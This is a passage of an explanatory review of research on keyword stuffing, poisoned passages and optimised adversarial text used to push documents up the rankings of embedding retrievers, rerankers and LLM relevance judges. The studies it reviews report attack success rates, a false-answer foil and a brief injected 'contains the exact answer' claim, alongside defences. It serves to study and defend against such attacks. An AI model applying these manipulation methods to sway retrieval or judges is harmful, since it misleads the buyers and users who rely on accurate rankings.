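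Students who lost gradually made their texts more like those of earlier winners. Raifer and colleagues show mathematically that this is a sensible strategy for an author who knows only past rankings and assumes that scores fall as documents move away from a single ideal in either direction. The winning texts tended to become more repetitive and to contain more of the query's words. Adding those words improved a losing student's chance of winning the next round, whether or not the previous winner had used them.

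To discourage stuffing, the organisers had five people check each text. If at least four judged it to be stuffed, it had a 50% chance of swapping places with the text ranked below it. The share of stuffed texts mostly fell until the fifth round, when the organisers increased the rewards for high ranks, and then rose again. Raifer and colleagues suspect that students had been losing interest and that the larger rewards renewed their interest. If so, the rewards affected stuffing more than the penalty did, and a supply contract is a much larger reward than exam credit.

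The share of relevant texts and the ranking quality both fell over the eight rounds. Competition may not explain the whole decline, because from the second round the organisers also rewarded texts that differed from a sample they had supplied, and some students responded by adding irrelevant material.

Imitation also occurs outside the classroom. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) finds that web documents that rose to the top for a query had become more similar to documents that had previously ranked highly for it.

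#### Competitions between language models

Language models can make this sort of imitation easy. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model with competing documents and their recent ranks. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), simulated suppliers ask a model why an AI search engine cites one document more often than another, then turn the explanation into general rules for rewriting. *RLRF* (2025) trains models as competing authors with reinforcement learning.

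*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a contest between documents over 20 rounds in six domains, including retail recommendations and news. One language model ranked the documents for each query. A statistical model then identified which five of 25 features, such as length, citations and similarity to the query, best distinguished the winners. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents in each round to match the winners on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third language model graded the documents' quality.

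Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. But in all six domains, resembling the winners became a less reliable sign of quality. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell by 0.068 on average, and in retail it fell from 0.110 to 0.063. These changes are small, and the correlations were weak from the start. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in three domains with randomly chosen features, the correlation fell much less or rose slightly. This suggests that most of the decline came from rewriting to rank higher, not from rewriting in general. An audit found fabricated content in only 3.4% of the rewrites, so the correlation could weaken even while the documents stayed mostly accurate.

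For questions that called for an explanation instead of a product, the simulation also measured the share of expected points that the generated answer covered, which is similar to decisive-fact recall. Between the start and end of the simulation, this share fell by 0.146 for general web questions and by 0.033 for news questions, but rose by 0.027 for debate questions. This is some evidence that competition can remove useful content from answers, but not that it generally does.

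These contests give authors a lot of information about their rivals. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) defends this for the web, where anyone can inspect competing documents on a results page. Bidders usually can't read each other's bids or see how the buyer's agent ranked them. This would make winners harder to imitate, but a bidder can still repeat the words of the buyer's questionnaire without copying a rival.

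### The wording test

The three measures describe what an agent reads. To check whether repetition also affects what it recommends, a tester can use the before-and-after comparison introduced with the definition of objectivity, called the wording test from here on. The tester can add or remove repetition, as long as the facts stay the same.

The tester has to ask the question many times with each version because a language model may not always give the same answer. Suppose the agent recommends A in 18 of 20 runs with the original documents and in 16 of 20 with the altered ones. The standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

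The question must stay the same, because its wording can also affect which websites a model cites. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions and a paraphrase of each. With the Gemini models, paraphrasing changed the set of cited websites for every question.

Someone should compare the original and the rewrite line by line to check that the facts have stayed the same. Changing "we usually ship within nine days" to "we ship within nine days", for example, changes what the supplier promises. Added words also lengthen the document and shift the chunk boundaries, which could separate a figure from its context. A control version with the same number of neutral words added shows how much of the change comes from length alone.

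If the recommendation changes, decisive-fact recall helps locate the cause. If recall fell, the agent probably lost the facts in retrieval. If recall stayed the same, the language model may have responded to the wording or to the order of the chunks. *What Gets Cited* (2026) isolates the model's response to its sources. It gives a language model two sources that differ in one content factor, hides the brand names and swaps the order of the sources to control for position. These two sources are the only search results, so the method can't detect a supplier that drops out of the top-k, and the wording test has to run the whole system, including the search.

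An agent can pass the wording test and still recommend the wrong supplier. If all three suppliers have already stuffed their documents and the agent recommends C, adding more repetition to C's document may not change the recommendation. Removing the repetition from all three would restore the original ranking, and the agent would recommend A. A tester who suspects the documents are already stuffed should remove repetition as well as add it.

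The number of stuffed documents matters too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that tests with a single optimising author can't predict what happens when many authors optimise, and that the first author's gain may fall to zero. It suggests testing with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the documents altered. With three suppliers, the tester can stuff none, one, two or all of the bids. In the example, C's context share rises from 20% to 80% when only C stuffs its bid, then falls to 40% when all three do, so C loses most of its advantage. A tester who looked only at C's share would conclude that competition had mostly solved the problem, but the agent still wouldn't have A's or B's delivery rate.

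## Experiments that add query keywords to irrelevant text

Researchers can measure how much repeated words help a passage by adding a question's words to an unrelated passage, putting it into a large collection and checking its rank. Since the passage contains no answer, a high rank must come from the added words. Tamber and Lin ran a detailed test of this kind on five embedding models, four rerankers and two model judges.

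Most of their tests used MS MARCO, which contains 8.8 million passages that average 58 words. For each question, they drew five random passages and made five scrambled ones from unrelated words. They then inserted either the question's keywords or the whole question, one to three times, and counted how often the altered passage reached the top five. Each test added only one altered passage, so the results don't show what a supplier could achieve with a whole brochure.

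### The effect of repetition

The table shows the percentage of random passages that reached the top five when the added words came at the start.

| Model | Keywords once | Keywords twice | Keywords three times | Whole question three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding models* | | | | |
| BGE-base | 1.0 | 9.9 | 19.4 | 42.9 |
| BGE-large | 0.6 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 34.0 |
| E5, supervised | 0.4 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
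| E5, unsupervised | 5.4 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 37.5 |
| Arctic-base | 2.1 | 15.5 | 24.7 | 42.5 |
| *Rerankers* | | | | |
| MiniLM | 28.0 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 50.9 |
| MonoT5-base | 22.9 | 38.4 | 42.5 | 61.2 |
| MonoT5-large | 16.3 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| RankT5-base | 6.8 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 42.5 |

One copy of the keywords had little effect on most of the embedding models, but three copies put 13% to 32% of the passages in the top five. This fits the toy model of embeddings, in which the score depends on how much of the text resembles the question. For a six-word question, one copy makes up about 9% of an average passage after insertion, and three copies make up about 24%.

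Whole questions worked better than keywords. Three copies of the question put 12% to 20% of the random passages in first place, ahead of every genuine answer. A whole question adds more words than keywords do, but word order may matter too. In all five embedding models, adding a second copy brought more passages into the top five than adding a third. The effect may have been levelling off, but Tamber and Lin stopped at three copies, so their results don't show where the gains end.

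Scrambled passages usually rose further than random ones. With three copies of the question added, 74.6% of the scrambled passages reached BGE-base's top five. Tamber and Lin suggest that the added words have more influence when the rest of the text has no coherent meaning. The explanation is similar in the toy model, where unrelated words point in many directions and partly cancel out. Someone would notice scrambled text in procurement, so it isn't a realistic threat there, and the results for random passages are the better guide.

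The kind of question also made a large difference. Tamber and Lin repeated the test on five specialised collections, inserting the question once at the start of a random passage. BGE-large ranked 42.3% of these passages in its top five for SciFact (scientific claims) and 29.2% for CLIMATE-FEVER (claims about climate change), but less than 7% for each of the other three collections. Tamber and Lin think this may be because the queries in SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER are statements to verify. Such statements may also be longer than ordinary search queries, so one copy takes up more of the passage. An agent that checks a statement such as "this supplier delivers 97% of its orders on time" could be more exposed than one that searches for "delivery reliability", but these tests didn't include procurement questions.

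### Position and model size

The added words worked best at the start of the passage for three of the four rerankers, the exception being RankT5-base. One copy of the keywords at the start put 28.0% of random passages in MiniLM's top five, compared with 4.9% in the middle and 7.8% at the end. One copy had little effect on most embedding models in any position, but unsupervised E5 put 37.3% of passages in its top five when the whole question came at the end and 18.4% when it came at the start.

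A supplier usually can't control where the buyer's system cuts a document into chunks, so it can't reliably place a phrase at the start of one. But it can repeat the phrase often enough that some copies land there. Tamber and Lin tested position with only one copy, so we don't know whether position still matters after several repeats.

Larger models were safer in some tests and less safe in others. With three copies of the keywords added, fewer random passages reached the top five in BGE-large (15.1%) than in BGE-base (19.4%). With one copy of the question added to scrambled passages, BGE-large did worse (18.6% against 9.5%). MonoT5-large (770 million parameters) also did better than MonoT5-base (220 million) on random passages but often worse on scrambled ones.

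A model's training may matter more than its size. Unsupervised E5, which was not trained on labelled search results, was the embedding model most affected by a single copy of the question. A single copy had almost no effect on the supervised version, but with two or three copies the effect was similar in both. So supervised training seems to have increased the repetition needed without removing the effect.

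### Rerankers

The rerankers' figures in the table are higher than the embedding models', but this doesn't show that rerankers are easier to fool. To reach an embedding model's top five, a passage had to beat all but four of 8.8 million others. The rerankers compared it with only about 100 candidates from a BM25 search. Those candidates are harder to beat than average, since they all share words with the question, but the rerankers' test still leaves out most of the collection.

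The test also assumes that the stuffed passage is already on the reranker's shortlist. In a system with keyword search, it probably would be, because Tamber and Lin added query words, and BM25 scores passages higher for containing them. In a system that uses only embeddings for the first search, the passage's embedding would have to be similar enough to the query's to make the shortlist.

A reranker can be expected to remove some of the stuffed passages that an embedding model ranks highly, but not all. When Tamber and Lin compared the embedding model BGE-large with the reranker MonoT5-large, they found that both ranked many of the same passages first, though each also made mistakes that the other did not.

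### Why model judges gave conflicting results

Of the two model judges, GPT-4o was almost unaffected by added keywords. Tamber and Lin used the four-point scale described earlier, on which 2 means highly relevant and 3 means perfectly relevant. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the keyword-injected passages, however many copies of the keywords they contained. The smaller Llama-3.1 8B gave those scores to fewer than 6% of passages in all but one setting. The exception was scrambled passages with the keywords at the end, where it gave a 2 or 3 to 22.3%.

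GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to 97.9% of relevant passages after Tamber and Lin put one random sentence at the start. A 2 fits such passages quite well, because the scale defines it as a passage whose answer may be hidden among extraneous information. It is more worrying that 53.2% received a 3, which is meant for passages dedicated to the question. With two random sentences, that share rose slightly, to 55.7%. A supplier could exploit this by attaching an unrelated sales claim to a real answer, but this is a different weakness from being swayed by repeated keywords.

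*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that judges resist keywords. The researchers inserted the question once into 100 random words and asked nine language models to grade the result. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% of these meaningless passages. It was fooled less often when the question's words were scattered through the passage, which suggests that word order affects a judge's grades.

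Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. The 26% figure is for a 2023 version of GPT-4, which Tamber and Lin didn't test. Alaofi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found it highly resilient, especially to random words, so the two studies agree on the one model they share. The prompt can't explain the difference, because Tamber and Lin took theirs from Alaofi and colleagues. Prompts do affect how vulnerable a judge is, though. GPT-4 made fewer such errors when it had to explain its rating or consider how useful the passage would be for a report.

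The studies also use different passages and count errors differently. Alaofi and colleagues used a second set of passages that search systems had returned for the question but that both human assessors and the model had rated irrelevant. Adding the question to these passages misled the models more often than adding it to random words, though GPT-4 mostly raised its rating only from 0 to 1 (related). Alaofi and colleagues counted a rating of 1 as an error, while Tamber and Lin counted only ratings of 2 or 3.

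GPT-4o's resistance also weakens when a passage is close to answering the question. Tamber and Lin put the question at the start of passages that GPT-4o had rated 2. It then raised 46.0% of them to 3 and lowered about 6%. The study reports no control with neutral words, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the question itself. Still, the result suggests that a judge good at rejecting empty text may be much less reliable with documents that are already on topic, such as competing bids.

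Alaofi and colleagues found a similar pattern in passages that nobody had altered. Irrelevant passages that GPT-4o wrongly judged relevant contained 81% of the question's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. This is only a correlation, but it shows how an honest specialist's repetitive page could get a high rating it doesn't deserve.

They also compared stuffing with a simple form of prompt injection, a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. This sentence fooled the models less often than the question's own words did. When the passage consisted of random words, all the larger models except Cohere's Command-R+ scored it 0 every time. A buyer who tests a judge only against hidden instructions could therefore miss its greater vulnerability to query keywords.

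Researchers and companies increasingly use model judges to check whether a search system returns relevant text, so these results matter for evaluation as well as ranking. A judge that gives higher scores for repeated words can miss the error when a search system ranks a stuffed document too highly. Alaofi and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with human assessors only imperfectly predicted how easily it could be fooled. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026), a self-described preliminary study, extends this research to keywords in several languages.

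### Plain stuffing and optimized text

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared plain stuffing with text written by their optimization program, GASLITE. They started with a short harmful statement that never reached the top ten by itself. For stuffing, they added the question once after the statement. GASLITE instead changed the added text word by word to bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's. The program needs access to the embedding model's internals, and its output usually reads like nonsense.

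They tested 50 questions on nine embedding models, again with MS MARCO. Plain stuffing put the statement in the top ten for between 31% and 96% of the questions, depending on the model, and in first place for between 6% and 84%. The optimized text came first every time. An older optimization method did worse than plain stuffing on three models, partly because its output changed when converted into ordinary text. Optimization can be much more effective, but stuffing takes no technical skill and still often works when the writer knows the question.

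One copy of the question was much more effective in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests than in Tamber and Lin's. Ben-Tov and Sharif report 90% in the top ten for Snowflake's Arctic model. Tamber and Lin put one copy at the end of random passages and report 0.6% in the top five for a later version of the same model. The difference between a top ten and a top five is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The length of the original text probably explains more. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples, the statement has 12 words and the question has four, so the question makes up a quarter of the combined text. Tamber and Lin would have needed about three copies of the query to reach that share in a passage of average length. If this explanation is right, short chunks are the most vulnerable. For example, an FAQ page could produce a chunk containing the buyer's question and one sentence that doesn't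 answer it.

Adding more copies doesn't always help. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated a single question until it filled the roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) available for added text, the repeated text did worse than one copy. Tamber and Lin found gains from three copies, but in longer passages, and van Marken and Petcu found that a score can fall after many repeats. Moderate repetition seems to be most effective, and it is also harder for a human reader to notice than heavy repetition.

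### How much of the question must the writer know?

Tamber and Lin argue that a writer can inject keywords without knowing the exact question, because the key terms are enough. But in their tests, they took those terms from the exact question, so the results don't show how well keyword injection works when a writer has to guess the terms.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested more directly whether keyword stuffing works when the exact questions must be guessed. They chose eight topics, including mortgages, vaccines and Harry Potter, and collected real search questions on each. They used half of the questions to write the added text and the other half to test it. On eight of the nine models, one stuffed passage did not reach the top ten for any test question. On the ninth, Contriever, it reached the top ten for 16.4% of them.

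Even ten stuffed passages had little effect on most models. On E5, they reached the top ten for 1% of the test questions about mortgages and 5% of those about Harry Potter, while optimized text did so for 72% and 81%. Stringing sample questions together apparently doesn't bring a passage close enough to their common theme.

Stuffing was almost useless when the writer didn't know the topic. With 100 stuffed passages aimed at all kinds of search questions, seven of the nine models ranked none of them in the top ten for any new question. The exceptions were Arctic, at 8.0%, and Contriever, at 0.4%.

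A bidder is in a much stronger position than this, because the buyer's questionnaire reveals both the topic and most of the wording. The agent may reword the questions before searching, but the reworded questions are still close to the originals. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that few of their test questions were as close to the ones they had used for writing as two paraphrases of the same sentence would be. Their low success rates therefore don't show that rewording would protect a buyer. Testing that would require stuffing a document with one version of a question and searching with several others.

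In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that real attackers rarely know the question or have access to the collection. Their method uses a language model to generate likely questions, and finds a few words that move a document away from those questions. Since the goal is to hide a document, their results don't show how well an attacker could promote one using guessed questions. The method could matter where outsiders can edit a rival's document, but a sealed bid wouldn't normally allow that.

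Li and colleagues also generated 240 texts on 24 topics and found that texts on the same topic usually lie close together in the embedding space. For an embedding model built on Qwen1.5-7B, the similarity between any two texts on chemical engineering was at least 0.67, and the similarity between one of those texts and a text on another topic was at most 0.58. A bid on the right subject therefore starts much closer to the buyer's question than a random passage. Its writer may need less repetition, and less knowledge of the question's exact wording, to move it up a few places in the ranking.

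### Newer embedding models

Most of the models above are small and predate 2025. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the known-question test on three newer ones, and plain stuffing worked on all of them. With Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 model built on a language model, the stuffed text reached the top ten for all 50 questions and came first for 98% of them. With Stella, also built on a language model, it reached the top ten for 80% and came first for 38%. With GTE-ModernBERT, it reached the top ten for 47% and came first for 16%.

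They tested only the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) reports another weakness in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often ranked irrelevant conversational text near the top. Putting an instruction in front of each query largely removed the problem. GTE and Stella models were much more stable without an instruction. The added text was ordinary conversation, not stuffed keywords, so the tests don't show whether an instruction would also reduce the effect of stuffing. A buyer shouldn't assume that tests of one configuration apply to another.

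In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested optimized text on eight embedding models with between 110 million and 8 billion parameters, including commercial models from OpenAI and Voyage. Larger, newer and commercial models were no more resistant. This is only indirect evidence about keyword stuffing, because a model could be vulnerable to optimized text and still give little weight to repeated words. Chang and colleagues also note that without optimization, text containing hidden instructions rarely turns up in the results for natural queries.

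The evidence on plain stuffing in recent embedding models is thin and comes mainly from one additional test with 50 known questions. It gives no reason to think the problem is solved in newer models, and Qwen3 did worse than any older model in the same study. None of these tests measured plain stuffing on commercial embedding models, which many companies use.

### Detecting the added words

Tamber and Lin also trained two classifiers to recognise altered passages. Across seven datasets, the better one missed at most 0.5% of passages with added keywords and 2.2% of those with added questions. The other missed up to 11.6% of passages with added questions, although the training of the two differed only in the examples of passages with stray sentences.

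False alarms could be a problem in a large collection. In one test, the better classifier wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary MS MARCO passages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 106,000 of the collection's 8.8 million passages. In a collection of informal financial questions and answers, it flagged 3.2% of the passages, while the other classifier flagged 12.6%.

These low miss rates may not carry over to supplier documents. The classifiers learned to recognise questions and keywords in random or scrambled text, where they are clearly out of place. In a brochure about deliveries, the words "delivery time" belong in almost every paragraph, so a classifier would have to distinguish normal repetition from excessive repetition.

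Tamber and Lin also tried a stricter prompt, instructing GPT-4o to withhold the top score of 3 from passages with unrelated content. On one dataset, this reduced the share of passages with random sentences that received a 3 from 42.5% to 9.8%. But it also made GPT-4o less accurate at its main task, as its ratings for ordinary passages moved further from those of human assessors.

### What irrelevant passages can't show

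Using irrelevant text makes it easy to isolate the effect of added words, but the test then differs from a supplier comparison, where all the bids are on topic and a stuffed bid usually contains some useful information. According to Chang and colleagues, even optimized text sometimes fails in collections with many relevant documents because the competition is stronger. An irrelevant passage with added keywords could therefore do worse in a folder of bids than it does on MS MARCO.

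A passage that is already fairly relevant needs a smaller increase in its score to reach first place. In another test, Tamber and Lin inserted the question once at the start of passages ranked fifth. BGE-large then ranked 54.6% of them first, and MonoT5-large ranked 71.1% first. When they did the same with random passages, BGE-large ranked none first and MonoT5-large ranked 4.5% first. Like the test of passages rated 2, this one had no control with neutral words, but the difference is large enough to suggest that figures for irrelevant text can greatly understate the risk from relevant text.

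These results don't show whether the agent lost the information it needed, because Tamber and Lin recorded where the altered passage ranked but not which facts remained in the top five. A random passage that reaches the top five pushes out one other passage, but the remaining four may still contain the answer. Even if the random passage ranks first, the agent still receives the correct answer if that answer only falls to second. Measuring the loss requires experiments in which a keyword-heavy document competes with one that contains the correct answer.

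## Experiments that set keyword-heavy documents against accurate ones

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest form of this competition, with one question and two texts. They first measured which features raise a text's score when both texts contain the answer. Then they removed the answer from one text and gave that text those features.

### Four preferences, tested one at a time

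The researchers took their material from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Albert Einstein, "educated at" and University of Zurich. A template turned the subject and relation into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"), with the object as the answer. The researchers used only facts stated in a single sentence of the article, so they could move or remove the answer by changing one sentence. Each test had 250 questions, and six embedding models scored two texts for each question.

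| Preference | Text expected to score higher | Comparison text |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Early matches | The answer sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Literal matches | The subject's name as in the question | A longer form of the name |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two more that name the subject | The answer sentence and two that don't |

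In all four tests, both texts contain the answer, so a model that responded only to the answer would score them about equally. Fayyaz and colleagues report the difference as a t-statistic:

t = average difference in score / standard error of that average

With 250 pairs, a t above 1.97 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The t-statistic measures how consistent a preference is across questions, not how many places a text would rise in a ranking.

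The models favoured short texts, early matches and literal matches most consistently, and repetition had a weaker effect. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tests with 200 pairs each and a slightly different set of six models, and found a significant preference in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test. The average absolute t-statistic was 15.6 for short texts, 5.3 for early matches and 5.2 for repetition. If the score differences follow a bell curve, a t of 5.2 over 200 pairs means the repetitive text scores higher in about 64% of pairs, and a t of 15.6 means the short text does in about 86%.

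The preference for short texts partly protects against stuffing. When Fayyaz and colleagues grouped texts by length and by number of mentions, scores rose with mentions but fell with length. Padding a text with repetitive sentences therefore raises its score by adding mentions but also lowers it by adding length. Splitting documents into fixed-length chunks largely removes the length penalty, as it does with BM25.

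In a further test, the researchers replaced the answer sentence with one that named the subject but didn't contain the answer. Most models scored the text with the answer higher, though the difference was often less consistent than in the other tests. The unsupervised version of Contriever tended to score the text without the answer higher.

Before designing these tests, the researchers examined 60 searches in which a model failed to find the right text. They attributed 33 failures at least partly to long documents, 19 to a model failing to account for the answer, 11 to literal matching and six to repetition. The sample is small and some failures had several causes, but the counts suggest that repetition was a minor problem in unaltered text.

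### A short text without the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues combined the preferences in a foil, a text that has the favoured features but no answer. It gives the subject's name twice and then adds one sentence that mentions the subject. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, that sentence is about the game's mixed reviews. The competing text contains the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences.

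The six models gave the answer text the higher score for only 0.4% to 2.4% of questions, or one to six out of 250. Random scoring would have got half of them right. Two more elaborate models did little better. ColBERTv2, which stores a separate embedding for each token, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, an 8-billion-parameter retriever trained for questions that require reasoning, reached 8.0%. The six main models could still find relevant documents in an ordinary search of about 106,000 documents from the same source, where their recall in the top ten was 53% to 63%.

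This is strong evidence that a text without the answer can outrank one that has it, but the test doesn't isolate repetition. The foil is also much shorter and names the subject at the start. The paper reports no version of the foil without the repeated name, so we can't tell how much the repetition added. The toy model predicts a large gap even without repetition. A text with one sentence out of nine close to the question scores 0.12, while a text made up only of such sentences scores near 1.

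The eight unrelated sentences also make the test harsh. In the game example, they describe a town in Nigeria. A supplier's delivery rate would normally appear among other sentences about the supplier, which would lower the score less. Still, the test is less artificial for a dense catalogue, where a chunk could hold one sentence on delivery and eight on warranties, packaging and certificates.

### The loss in answer accuracy

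Fayyaz and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini one document per question and measured how often they answered correctly. They also tested a poisoned foil, which adds a sentence with a false answer. Five of the six embedding models scored the poisoned foil above the answer text for every question, and the sixth, unsupervised Contriever, did so for 98.8% of questions.

| Document provided | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
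|---|---|---|
| Text with the answer | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| No document | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil without the answer | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Foil with a false answer | 32.0% | 30.8% |

The paper's headline loss of 34% is a drop of 34 percentage points for GPT-4o between having no document and having the poisoned foil. That drop depends on the false answer, so it overstates the effect of keyword stuffing alone. With the plain foil, GPT-4o scored only 2 points lower than with no document and GPT-4o-mini scored 8 points lower, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information.

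For a buyer, the more relevant comparison is with the answer text, which the agent would have read if the ranking had worked. GPT-4o scored 30.8 points lower with the plain foil than with the answer text, and GPT-4o-mini scored 44 points lower. The drop may be larger for private documents. The questions were about Wikipedia subjects, and GPT-4o answered almost two thirds of them from memory. It couldn't have learned a supplier's confidential delivery rate in training, so without the right chunk it would have to guess or decline to answer.

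Each model read only one document. An agent that reads five chunks might receive both the foil and the answer, and Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test whether the foil would make the agent's response worse in that case. They suggest that enough foils could fill the whole top-k, but didn't test this either.

### Accidental keyword density

The company collection described by Liu and colleagues is a much less artificial case. The guideline on assessing cross-border data transfers ranked sixth among 471 documents, while automotive texts that repeated the question's words ranked fourth, fifth and seventh. The failure looks less dramatic in the full ranking, because the top three documents were draft regulations on the same kind of assessment, which Liu and colleagues also consider relevant. An agent reading the top five documents would have received three useful drafts and two automotive texts,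 but not the guideline that sets out the procedure.

The keyword density here was accidental, since a guideline on data collected by cars will naturally mention data and security in most paragraphs. A rule against manipulation would not have helped, because the automotive texts were good documents for a different question.

The system's design may have made the problem worse. It split the files into chunks of 4,096 characters but averaged the chunks' embeddings into one per file. This is close to the toy model, in which a few relevant sentences have little weight in a long text. If the system had ranked chunks separately, a chunk from the guideline's procedure section might have done better, or worse because it lacked the question's words. One query isn't enough to tell which would have happened or how often such failures occur.

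### Eight constructed themes

Liu and colleagues wrote a small collection of documents to test this failure under controlled conditions. It covers eight themes, five in Chinese and three in English, including data transfers, treating a cough with traditional Chinese medicine, and a well-known reasoning test in psychology. Each theme has one document with the answer, two stuffed documents that repeat the question's words without answering it, and other documents that are close to the topic or unrelated.

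With ordinary embedding similarity, the answer never ranked first. Its mean rank was 2.88, compared with 2.00 for the stuffed documents. A trained reranker with 568 million parameters improved the answer's mean rank only to 2.63. The answer rose from fourth to second in one theme and kept its rank in the other seven. The stuffed documents stayed near the top, with a mean rank of 2.06.

Tamber and Lin's results suggest that a reranker should remove some stuffed passages. The reranker may have had so little effect here because the stuffed texts were on topic and contained no random sentences that would have made them easier to detect.

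How much this would harm an agent depends on k, the number of results it reads. The answer's worst rank was fifth, so an agent with k = 5 would have read it in every theme. With k = 3 it would have missed two answers, and with k = 1 all eight. But each theme had only two stuffed documents, and a supplier whose long brochure produces five stuffed chunks could take more of the top ranks.

### Scoring the words that remain

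Liu and colleagues' remedy removes the words a document shares with the question and scores what is left. It works in four steps:

1. The system fetches a shortlist by embedding similarity, as usual.
2. It extracts up to ten keywords from the question and up to fifteen from each document on the shortlist. Each keyword gets a weight, which is higher for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere.
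3. It deletes every document keyword that also appears among the question's keywords, or whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with one of them.
4. It averages the embeddings of the remaining keywords, using their weights, and reorders the shortlist by the cosine similarity between this average and the question.

In symbols, if the remaining keywords have weights w and embeddings e, the average is

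v = sum of (w × e) / sum of w

and the new score is the cosine similarity of v and the question's embedding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is at (1, 0). The guideline's remaining keywords are "risk" at (0.5, 0.87) with weight 2 and "contract" at (0.2, 0.98) with weight 1. Their average is about (0.40, 0.91), and the guideline scores 0.40. If "camera" at (0.1, 0.99) is all that remains of the automotive text, it scores 0.10. A text that contains only the question's words has nothing left to score and drops down the list.

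| Ranking method | Mean rank of the answer | Mean rank of stuffed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Trained reranker | 2.63 | 2.06 |
| Remaining words, only exact matches deleted | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| Remaining words, close synonyms deleted too | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| Equal mix of similarity and the synonym version | 1.38 | 3.13 |

The synonym rule was crucial. When the system deleted only exact matches, automotive vocabulary survived in the data-transfer theme, and the answer fell from fifth to sixth. Liu and colleagues added the rule after analysing failures like this one, then reported its success on the same eight themes, so the method would probably do worse than 1.25 on new stuffed texts. In the company collection, the older exact-match version moved the guideline from sixth place into the top three.

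Liu and colleagues justify the method with a causal diagram in which the shared words give rise to both the question and the document, while the remaining words give rise to the document and the ideal answer. The question and the remaining words start out independent. Once the system has selected a document, they become associated, because both helped to determine which document it selected. Statisticians call this conditioning on a collider. The argument shows only that the two should be associated. The score also assumes that documents with the answer have remaining words *closer* to the question, which the argument doesn't establish. Liu and colleagues call the causal argument a heuristic and rely on the experiments for proof.

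### Why the remedy fails on public benchmarks

They also tested the method on three public collections in which nobody had planted stuffed documents. They measured ranking quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results (nDCG@10). This measure gives credit for each relevant document, with less credit further down the list:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i from 1 to 10 of relevance(i) / log2(i + 1)

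nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / the highest DCG@10 any ordering could achieve

If only one document is relevant, the result is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.36 when it ranks sixth and 0 when it ranks below tenth. A collection's score is the average over all its questions.

| Collection | Similarity | Trained reranker | Remaining words | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.157 | 0.550 |
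| NFCorpus | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.136 | 0.266 |
| ArguAna | 0.398 | 0.470 | 0.213 | 0.316 |

On SciFact, where the task is to find evidence for scientific claims among about 5,000 abstracts, the remedy scored three quarters lower than the baseline. The average number of relevant abstracts in the top five fell from about 0.80 to 0.17, so an agent using the remedy would usually have had no relevant abstract to answer from. The reranker, which hardly helped with stuffed documents, performed best on all three collections.

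Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the questions relate to their answers. A SciFact claim restates the finding of the abstract that supports it. If the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure, the right abstract will almost certainly mention the drug and blood pressure. Deleting those words removes the best evidence that the abstract is relevant, so the score then depends on whatever else the abstract mentions. The same is true of ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counter-arguments, because a counter-argument reuses the terms of the argument it answers.

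They ruled out two other explanations. On average, at most 0.4% of documents had no words left after deletion, so empty lists didn't explain the method's failure. The method also did worse than the baseline both on questions that shared many words with the retrieved documents and on questions that shared few.

The rules of probability explain how the same signal can point in opposite directions. A strong word match changes the odds that a document contains the answer by the ratio

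share of answer documents that match strongly / share of other documents that match strongly

Suppose that 80% of documents containing the answer match strongly, but only 4% of the others do. A strong match then multiplies the odds that a document contains the answer by 20. If stuffing or accidental density raises the 4% to 80%, the ratio falls to 1 and a match is not evidence either way. If the wrong documents match more often than the right ones, as in the eight themes, the ratio is below 1 and a match counts against a document. The remedy assumes this last case and performs badly in the first.

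### Deciding whether to use the remedy

A system could avoid this loss if it knew when word matches were misleading. Liu and colleagues tried to detect this for each question from simple statistics, such as the share of keywords the question had in common with the top results. This didn't work because the ranges overlapped. The median share was 0.21 to 0.37 in the public collections and 0.25 to 0.46 in the eight themes. The same share can be helpful or misleading, and a system can't tell which without knowing which documents are relevant.

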